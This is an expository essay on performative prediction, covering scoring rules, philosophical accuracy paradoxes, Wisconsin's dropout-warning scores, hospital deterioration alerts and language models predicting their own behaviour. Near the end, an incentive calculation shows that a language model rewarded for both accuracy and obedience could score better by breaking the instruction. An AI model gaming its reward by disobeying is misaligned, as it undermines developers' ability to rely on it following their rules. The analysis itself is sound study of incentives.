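These results assume that the payer sees only the report and one outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a model that allows audits. Strictly proper rules also fail to deter manipulation in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it.

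### A calibrated predictor that explains nothing

Choosing forecasts for their consistency can favor uninformative ones, just as choosing them for accuracy can favor false ones. In the example from Perdomo where the response always differs from the prediction by 0.01, the mixture of predictions that almost perfectly passes every continuous test of calibration contains only predictions near 1/2. The event happens about half the time, so the mixture's loss is about 1/4. This is the full variance of the outcomes, so the predictions explain none of the variation.

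A predictor that always announces 0 has a loss of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1 percent of the time. Always announcing 1 gives the same loss. The mixture is practically the worst choice, since the highest loss of any single prediction is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51. The forecasts 0 and 1 fail the calibration tests by only one percentage point, and removing that error would remove almost all the information in the forecasts.

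This can also happen when the chance varies continuously with the prediction. In Leap, the chance of clearing the chasm equals the jumper's confidence, so credences of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all exactly calibrated, but 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 and the other two have no loss.

A developer may not notice that her stable model is far from optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data that a stable model produces. To find out whether a different model would do better on the data it would itself produce, she generally has to deploy it or know how people would respond to it. If the loss is strongly convex and the data are not very sensitive to the model, stable and optimal models lie close together.

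### Believing falsely to be right more often

In 2013 Greaves asked whether a person should choose her credences for the accuracy they would bring about. In Leap, choosing this way favours a credence of 1 or 0 over a credence of 1/2, but does not favour either of those over the other. In Greaves's most troubling case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Other children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is q, each child in the summerhouse will come out with probability 1 − q/2.

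Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, as she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 1/2, and her expected total squared error is 10 × 1/4, or 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her only error is then about the child she sees, for a total of 1. With more than four children in the summerhouse, denying what she sees gives the lower total.

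Greaves thought it clear that Emily should believe what she sees. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Greaves's agents knowingly adopt false beliefs only in cases with several propositions, where an error about one allows greater accuracy about the others. The newspaper's forecast shows that one proposition is enough if an error about its probability makes the outcome more predictable.

The philosopher James Joyce replied that accuracy is a standard for judging credences in light of the evidence, and that it gives people no reason to arrange the facts to suit their credences. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein defended a similar view on the grounds that actions are supposed to change the world, while beliefs are supposed to fit it. So we should compare Emily's possible credences against the same facts. Wherever the other children are, being certain that there is a child in front of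 her is more accurate than being certain that there isn't.

This comparison has the same form as the test for performative stability. A developer testing for stability holds fixed the data that the deployed model produced and compares other models on those data. Greaves's accuracy-seeker is more like a developer looking for an optimal model, who lets the data change with each model she considers.

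### Caie's accuracy argument

Caie used the second kind of comparison to argue against the probability axioms, adding up the squared errors of Annie's credences in π and in its negation. If she obeys the axioms, her credences are x and 1 − x. For x below 1/2, π is true and the total is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. For x of 1/2 or more, π is false and the total is 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. But the credences that Caie also found closest to the frequencies, 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation, have a total of 0.25, which is lower than for any other pair. So if Annie should have the most accurate credences possible, she should break the axioms.

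Joyce's 1998 argument from accuracy seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. It holds that credences are irrational if some alternative is more accurate whatever the facts are. Compare the credences 1/2 and 1 with 1/4 and 3/4, which obey the axioms:

| Credences in π and its negation | Total if π is true | Total if π is false | Total if Annie adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
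| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The second pair does better whether π is true or false. But if Annie adopted it, π would be true, and her error would be more than four times as large as before. Caie thinks only the last column should matter to her.

Campbell-Moore thinks we should give up this standard rather than the requirements it conflicts with. Its results are too easy to manipulate, because the diagonal lemma lets us design a sentence that is true for whatever combinations of credences we choose. Her sentence δ, for example, is true exactly when Annie's credence in δ is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.55 while her credence in the negation of δ is at least 0.2. By squared error, the best credences for δ and its negation are 0.55 and 0.2, with a total error of 0.2425. If we measure error by the logarithm of the credence given to the truth, the best credences are 0.5 and 0. With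 Caie's kind of comparison, then, what Annie must believe depends on which measure of accuracy we pick, whereas many reasonable measures agree on the probability axioms when we use Joyce's.

Campbell-Moore suggests that Annie should instead judge other credences by the ones she has, which brings back the demand for stability. No single credence in π passes this test if Annie knows that she has it. But one of Campbell-Moore's theories lets Annie have a set of credence functions, and some sets come out best when she judges by them. These sets are the theory's fixed points. Campbell-Moore therefore keeps the demand for consistency but gives up single numbers. Caie keeps single numbers and gives up the axioms. His earlier dissertation, *Paradox and Belief* (2011), explored another option, which is to keep the principles of rational credence and let claims about a person's beliefs violate classical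 logic.

### Do the replies cover π?

π complicates Joyce's and Konek and Levinstein's way of comparing credences. Even if Alice's boss has a rule to promote her only when her credence in the promotion is below 1/2, we can imagine that he breaks the rule and promotes her when she is certain of it. So it makes sense to say that certainty would fit the fact of her promotion. But Annie cannot be certain of π while π is true. When we call a credence of 1 the best fit for the truth of π, we are assessing a combination that logic rules out.

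A defender can answer that accuracy is a relation between credences and truth values, and that we can measure it whether or not Annie could have those credences in that situation. This reply treats causal and semantic dependence alike, but it makes it harder to explain why Annie should care about the measurement. Caie made the same complaint about the suggestion that someone else might hold her credences. In both cases, the reply also only removes the incentive to change the facts. If Alice and Annie know their own credences and the rule, they also know the facts, and given those facts some other credence would always be more accurate.

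The conflict between consistency and accuracy differs between π and the bank run, and chance explains the difference better than causation does. When the truth of a sentence depends only on Annie's credence, there is no variance. If she has a self-consistent credence in the sentence, her loss is zero, so no other credence can be more accurate. She has to choose between consistency and accuracy only if no credence is consistent.

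This changes if chance plays a part, even when the dependence is semantic. Suppose a machine draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a sentence states that the number is greater than half of Annie's credence in that sentence. If her credence is p, the response is 1 − p/2. The self-consistent credence is 2/3, with a loss of 0.222, but a credence of 0.625 has a loss of 0.219. Like the newspaper, Annie can therefore gain accuracy by being wrong about the probability, but she does so without causing anything.

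### Paying only for the gap

If squared error tempts a forecaster to reduce the variance, we can stop paying her for it. Boeken and colleagues score only the estimated gap. Suppose that she makes the same forecast f on n occasions and the event happens on a fraction p̂ of them. They use

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the sample, and the average value of the whole expression equals the squared gap. When a fixed point exists, the forecaster can do no better than to report one. The method needs at least two occasions, so it suits a lender with many similar customers better than a newspaper writing about one bank.

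Conditional forecasts avoid the problem differently. In the Covid example, the forecaster can announce that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever the authorities decide. She can condition on their decision because the forecast affects the outbreak only through it. No such intermediate step lies between Annie's credence and the truth of π. She can be certain that π is true if her credence is below 1/2 and false otherwise, but she already knew that.

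But conditional forecasts create a new incentive problem. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker chooses whichever of two options has the higher predicted chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the decision-maker picks the better option, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she instead reports 0.2 for the better option, the decision-maker picks the other one, so her false forecast is never tested. She is then scored only on the option whose chance she reported correctly, and her expected squared error falls to 0.1875.

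A forecaster who shares in the success of the decision has no reason to do this. Boeken and colleagues show that if the options differ in expected value by more than a known amount, one can pay the forecaster according to the decision-maker's benefit, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Her best strategy is to guide the decision-maker to the best option and forecast its result correctly.

### When to require a fixed point

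The most accurate prediction can be bad for the people it is about. Suppose that a clinic's treatment lowers the risk of relapse from 0.9 to 0.5, and that doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 0.7. No score is self-consistent. A score of 0.7 leads to treatment and has a loss of 0.29. A score just below 0.7 leads to no treatment and has a loss of only about 0.13, because relapse is easier to predict at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.5. A developer who minimized the loss would therefore choose the lower score, and patients would not get a treatment that works.

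A forecast should be a fixed point when readers take the published number as the chance of the event and base decisions on it. A depositor who reads that a run has a probability of 0.1 needs that to be the probability after everyone has read the newspaper. The most accurate report would mislead her, and she couldn't correct for this without knowing the response function. If no fixed point exists, as at the clinic, a forecast for each possible decision is more useful to the doctors than any single score, because they can compare the risks with and without treatment.

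But a forecaster cannot use consistency to choose between fixed points. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both come true, with the same squared error of 0.09, so neither the gap nor the squared error is a reason for the newspaper to prefer 0.1. The reason to publish 0.1 is that fewer banks would fail.

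## Where deployed machine-learning systems fall

The voters, the clinic and the newspaper in the earlier examples had response functions that somebody wrote down. The developer of a real system has to measure the response, which is hard because each person gets only one prediction. To find it for a student, she would need to know whether the same student would have graduated with a different score. Four questions help her guess its shape before she measures anything:

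- Do people respond to the exact prediction for one case, or to an aggregate of many?
- Is there a cutoff at which their action changes?
- How much do noise and differences between people smooth the response?
- Does anyone act against the prediction on purpose?

Some kinds of noise leave the jump at an alert's cutoff in place. If half the doctors ignore the alert, the jump is half as large. Errors in a blood pressure reading change which patients score above the cutoff, but the alert still goes off at the same score. The jump becomes a slope only if people misread the score or apply different cutoffs.

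People can also act against a prediction without wanting it to be wrong. A school counsellor who helps a student with a low predicted chance of graduating makes the prediction too low, but she does not want students with high predictions to fail. Scriven's Avoider wants every prediction to be wrong, so his response jumps from 1 to 0. A helper's response usually jumps only by the size of the help's effect.

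### A dropout score in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It estimated the probability that each public-school student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 eighth-graders.

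The models used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, disciplinary record, race, family income and facts about the school. School staff could look up their students' scores on a website. They also saw a risk label, which the system computed by adding and subtracting a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, and comparing the results with 0.785:

- A student was at high risk if the score plus the margin was below 0.785, which means a score below about 0.755.
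- A student was at low risk if the score minus the margin was above 0.785, which means a score above about 0.815.
- Everyone in between was at moderate risk.

About 11 percent of students got the high-risk label and 6 percent got the moderate-risk label. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what the schools did.

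As designed, this system closely resembles the clinic with its treatment threshold. Counsellors respond to an individual student's label, and a computer applies the cutoff exactly. A lower score should also bring more help and so a better chance of graduating, which is the kind of response that can eliminate a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a self-negating prophecy.

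Students could in principle act against the prediction too. Two Black students wrote in The Markup (2023), a news outlet that had investigated DEWS, that the high-risk label is discouraging and that they had "proved the algorithm wrong". They describe succeeding despite a prediction, which does not show that the prediction changed what they did. They also reported that many students were surprised to learn of the system, and a student who doesn't know about a score cannot deliberately act against it.

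The labels did sort students by risk. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. But we can't infer the response function from these rates, because the three groups contain different students, and graduation rates would rise steeply with scores even if the scores never affected anyone.

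### Did graduation jump at the cutoff?

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to isolate the effect of the label. Students just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, using only students within 0.01 of the cutoff, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They included only the roughly two thirds of districts that logged on to the website at least once a year.

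| Change of label | Distance from cutoff | Students | Estimated change in graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

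Every estimate has the hoped-for sign, but every interval includes zero. At the lower standard of 75 percent confidence, the main interval excludes zero, running from 0.8 to 8.7 points, but Perdomo and colleagues do not treat this as conclusive. The estimate halves when the researchers double the distance from the cutoff. Among subgroups, the estimate was about 0 for girls, 1.8 points for non-White students and 2.8 points for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, all with wide intervals that include zero.

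The problem is that the estimate is imprecise. Its interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a jump only if the true jump was nearly 10 points. To detect a jump of 4.8 points with the same probability, it would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff. The usual ways such a design fails don't seem to explain the result. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, as they might if someone had manipulated them, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

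The researchers also tried a test that does not focus on the cutoff. If the predictions changed outcomes, knowing them should improve forecasts of graduation even when all the features used to make them are already known. The researchers trained one model with the DEWS scores and labels and one without, and the two were equally accurate, each with a squared error of 0.052. However, the test works only if students with the same features sometimes got different predictions. The only source of such variation was the yearly change of model, and the variation may have been too small.

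Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore overstate the result when they cite this study as showing empirically that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. They give an inequality in which students above the cutoff are much less likely to graduate than students at or below it. If this compares everyone on each side, it has the group rates backwards. They presumably mean students right at the cutoff, but the study could not reliably rule out that the label had no effect on those students. In a later paper, they call the assumption of continuity "patently false in practice" and cite the same study, along with others from medicine and online search. The label does jump at the cutoff in Wisconsin, but this does not show that the likelihood of graduation jumps too.

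None of this affects their theorem about stable mixtures, but it does affect how often one should expect to need it.

Several things could prevent a jump in labels from producing a jump in graduation. Staff may never open the website, or they may know a struggling student well enough to help without it. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to help labeled students effectively. Two earlier randomized trials of early warning systems in other schools are consistent with this. The larger trial covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students, and after a year it found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

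### What a five-point jump would do

Suppose the main estimate is exactly right, so the high-risk label raises every student's chance of graduating by 0.048. Suppose also that students get the label if their score is below 0.755. Let u be a student's chance of graduating without the label.

If u is at least 0.755, a score of u is self-consistent because the student is not labeled. If u is below 0.707, a score of u + 0.048 is self-consistent because it is still low enough for the student to be labeled. Only students with u between 0.707 and 0.755 have no self-consistent score, and the best score for them is off by at most half the jump, or 0.024. Even if the jump were 0.116, the top of the confidence interval, the unavoidable error would be at most 0.058, compared with 0.5 for π.

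DEWS scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, by far more than self-defeating predictions could explain. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would have put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk. The 45-point error for White students comes from ordinary miscalibration.

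Retraining had little time to cause problems either. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because nobody knew yet whether later students would graduate. The first scores date from 2013–14, so on that schedule scores could affect a later model only from 2018–19 on, five years before the system ended. Each model also averaged over five cohorts. If there was an oscillation like the clinic's, DEWS did not run long enough to complete many cycles.

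Perdomo and colleagues propose dropping individual scores and directing help according to the features of schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of students who scored lowest under such a model, 68 percent graduated. The rate was 61 percent for the lowest 11 percent by individual scores, so both methods find students with plenty of room to improve. The proposal changes the answer to the question about aggregates, since a student's own record would no longer affect the help she gets. It would not necessarily make the response smoother, because a whole district could cross the cutoff at once.

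### Hospital alerts

A hospital alert is more likely to produce a visible jump, because it reaches a clinician within minutes and calls for a specific response. Many American hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that is updated every 15 minutes, to predict whether a patient is about to get worse. Getting worse here means a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac or respiratory arrest, or death.

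In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied four units at Stanford Hospital in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers compared 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the cutoff.

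The alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care, meaning any of the first three events, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same analysis on patients whose scores clinicians never saw found no significant jump at the cutoff, as expected. The evidence for the drop is fragile, because the interval includes zero when the comparison extends to patients more than 9 points from the cutoff. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6, so a large effect in either direction is possible.

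Two of the three escalations are also decisions by clinicians. A team that has just discussed a patient may be less inclined to call for help, whether or not the patient is doing better. The study can't separate this from a real improvement, and it measured only the combined effect of the score, alert and meeting.

The same score can make its own prediction more likely to come true when a hospital sends the alerts directly to its rapid response team, as 11 hospitals in New Jersey's RWJBarnabas system do. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that calls to that team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent of high-risk stays. These calls are part of the event the score predicts, so the alerts seem to have been self-fulfilling for calls. They may have been self-defeating for deaths, which fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent among high-risk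 patients.

These figures compare 23,132 patients before and after the change, and staff training changed at the same time. The odds of death fell by 24 percent, or by 18 percent after adjustment for differences between patients. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, describes another hospital tool that appeared to reduce deaths in a before-and-after comparison. When its evaluators added a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect. The size of the RWJBarnabas effect and its shape around the cutoff are therefore unclear.

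A randomized trial gives stronger evidence that a warning system can change outcomes. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes one with 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, in which an algorithm processed nurses' documentation in real time. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent in units with the system and 0.95 percent in units without it. But the trial compared having the system with not having it. It did not estimate the effect of a slight rise in a patient's score, so it doesn't show whether outcomes change gradually or abruptly as the score rises.

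The Deterioration Index also isn't a probability. In Stanford's validation, only about a fifth of the alerts at a cutoff of 65 were correct, so a score of 65 does not mean a 65 percent risk. A hospital would have to convert scores into risks before it could check whether a prediction is self-consistent. If the risk jumps by 10.4 percentage points at the cutoff, the best prediction for a patient near it would then miss the actual risk by at most 5.2 points.

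### Loans, routes, recommendations and polls

For lending and navigation, the evidence consists mostly of examples and simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that grants a loan if the predicted risk of default is below a threshold. Even if the cutoff is exact, it doesn't produce a measurable jump in defaults, because people who get no loan can't default on it. To measure defaults above the threshold, the bank would have to lend to some of those applicants. Applicants who pay off a credit card to improve their score aren't acting against the prediction, since they want a more favorable one and are happy for it to be right.

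In navigation, the response to a prediction depends on many drivers at once. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert, and each takes the road with the shorter predicted time. The main road takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. If the predicted time for the side road is below 30 minutes, everyone takes it and the drive takes 40. If the predicted time is above 30, no one takes it and the drive would take only 20. Only a prediction of exactly 30 minutes can be correct, and only if half the drivers take each road.

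Now suppose that drivers differ in how long a trip on the side road they will accept, with limits spread evenly from 10 to 50 minutes. If the prediction is p, a share (50 − p)/40 of them take the side road, and it takes

20 + 20 × (50 − p)/40 = 45 − p/2 minutes.

The response is now a line with slope −1/2 and a fixed point at 30, and repeated correction converges to that point. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a varied group of people can respond smoothly in aggregate even if each person has a sharp cutoff.

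Recommendations can also respond abruptly, because a tiny change in a predicted score can move a video from second place to first. But the response jumps upward, as in the handstand example. If r never decreases as p increases, a fixed point exists however many jumps r has. To prove this, let s be the least upper bound of all predictions p with p ≤ r(p). For each of these, p ≤ r(p) ≤ r(s), so s ≤ r(s). Then r(s) ≤ r(r(s)), so r(s) is itself one of these predictions and cannot exceed s. Therefore r(s) = s.

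This is a simple case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem. It applies to one video at a time, because when several compete for the top position, a higher prediction for one can mean fewer views for another.

Polls probably belong with the varied drivers, because voters react at different points. That suggests a slope, though its strength is in dispute.

| Setting | What people respond to | Cutoff | Smoothing | Who acts against the prediction | Evidence on the response |
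|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin dropout labels | one student's label | exact | little at the label; schools differ in using it | schools, to help | no reliable jump in graduation |
| Stanford alerts | one patient's score | exact | little | clinicians, to help | fragile jump in escalations, none detected in deaths |
| Loans | one applicant's score | often exact | little | usually nobody | no outcome for refused applicants |
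| Navigation | routes of many drivers | where the routes tie | drivers' habits | drivers who avoid the crowd | slope or jump inferred |
| Recommendations | position in a list | where two items swap | visitors' tastes | usually nobody | upward jumps inferred |
| Polls | published vote shares | each voter's own | large | underdog voters | slope inferred, size disputed |

A downward jump large enough to matter needs both an exact cutoff and an action that strongly changes the outcome. The measured cases have an exact cutoff, but the effect of the action is modest or uncertain.

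### Language models that predict themselves

Language models can predict their own behaviour, as Annie can, but their predictions are surprisingly inaccurate, whereas she is certain of her credences. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in a certain way with the measured rates. The correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, and 0.19 when they were given a record of their own past behaviour. (Perfect predictions would have a correlation of 1, although noise in the measurements lowers the achievable maximum.) A different model given the same records did better, with a correlation of 0.28.

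A model that predicts its own answer creates a feedback loop only if the prediction can affect the answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a model an ethical dilemma and asks it to predict the probabilities that it will state after reasoning step by step. If the model reasons in a separate run that does not include the prediction, the prediction cannot affect the answer, so the response function is flat. If the prediction stays in the text that the model reads while answering, it may move the answer toward or away from the predicted one. One could measure this effect by replacing the model's prediction with different ones and counting the answers that follow each.

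Forecasts of other events can affect which outcomes are recorded without changing the outcomes themselves. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested models on eight small machine-learning tasks and found no sign that the models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models. The forecast doesn't change how well an idea works. But if a laboratory ran only the ideas with high forecasts, it would, like the bank, see results from only one side of the cutoff, and it would never find out which low forecasts were wrong.

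A slower feedback loop could run through training data. People publish predictions about how language models will behave, and later models may learn from these texts. The response has a positive slope if a model picks up the predicted behaviour, and a negative slope if developers read the predictions and train the behaviour away. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the experiments above do not measure either. A gradual response seems more likely than a jump, since one prediction is a tiny part of the training data. A developer who withholds a model whenever a predicted risk exceeds a limit would add a cutoff, but through her decision rather than through the training text.

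### A model told to contradict its own number

A single instruction can create the jump that is so hard to find in schools and hospitals. Suppose someone tells a language model to write a whole number from 0 to 100, its probability in percent of answering yes, and then to answer yes only if that number is below 50. If the model always follows the instruction, its probability of answering yes after writing the number s is

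r(s) = 1 if s < 50, and 0 if s ≥ 50.

This is the response function of π with percentages in place of credences, so every number misses by at least 50 points.

The model writes a number and then compares it with 50. The dependence is causal, because the number affects the answer by being in the text the model reads, and no sentence here states its own probability. The cutoff is still as sharp as the one in π, because the model only has to compare digits. Its poor self-knowledge doesn't matter, because it can read the number it wrote.

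The model's prediction can still allow for the chance that it won't follow the instruction, just as Annie could doubt the headset. A model that follows the instruction less reliably can give a more accurate number. Suppose a model follows the instruction 98 percent of the time, whatever number it writes. If it writes 50, it answers yes 2 percent of the time, so the number is wrong by 48 points. If it followed the instruction only 60 percent of the time, 50 would be wrong by 10 points.

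So a developer who rewards a model for both accurate numbers and obedience gives it a task it cannot fully achieve. If she penalizes inaccuracy by squared error, an obedient model does best by always writing 50 and answering no, with a penalty of 1/4. If she penalizes disobedience by less than 1/4, the model does better by writing 0 and answering no, which is perfectly accurate but breaks the rule. This is a calculation about incentives, and an experiment might turn out differently because a real model may not find the best strategy.

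### What sampling changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable one. The same prompt then produces the same number and the same answer each time (apart from small computational differences), and an obedient model is wrong by at least 50 points in every run.

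With random sampling, the probability of a yes changes during the run. Suppose the model writes 49 half the time and 50 half the time. Before it writes either number, the probability that it will answer yes is 50 percent, so 50 is correct for that moment and 49 is off by one point. After it writes the number, the probability is either 0 or 100 percent.

Whether the model is calibrated therefore depends on how someone checks it. Over many runs, the average number is 49.5 and about half the answers are yes. But if the checker groups the runs by number, every 49 goes with a yes and every 50 with a no. A stable mixture has the same weakness.

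The instruction could also refer to the model's actual probability and leave out the written number: answer yes only if your probability of answering yes is below 50 percent. Let q be the probability that the model really assigns to yes when it reads this. If q is below 1/2, the correct answer is yes, which it gives with probability q. If q is 1/2 or more, the correct answer is no, which it gives with probability 1 − q. So

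the probability of a correct answer = the smaller of q and 1 − q,

which is never more than 1/2. The same formula limited Annie's trust in the headset, but there it described what she could believe, and here it describes how often the model can succeed. No training can raise the limit. With a written number, the model can follow the instruction every time and has to give up accuracy. Without one, it has to disobey at least half the time.

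An engineer might try to help by reading q from the software and inserting it in the prompt, but the new prompt has its own q. If the model follows the rule for the inserted number, inserting 0 makes a yes certain, so the new q is 100. Inserting 100 then makes a no certain, which returns q to 0.
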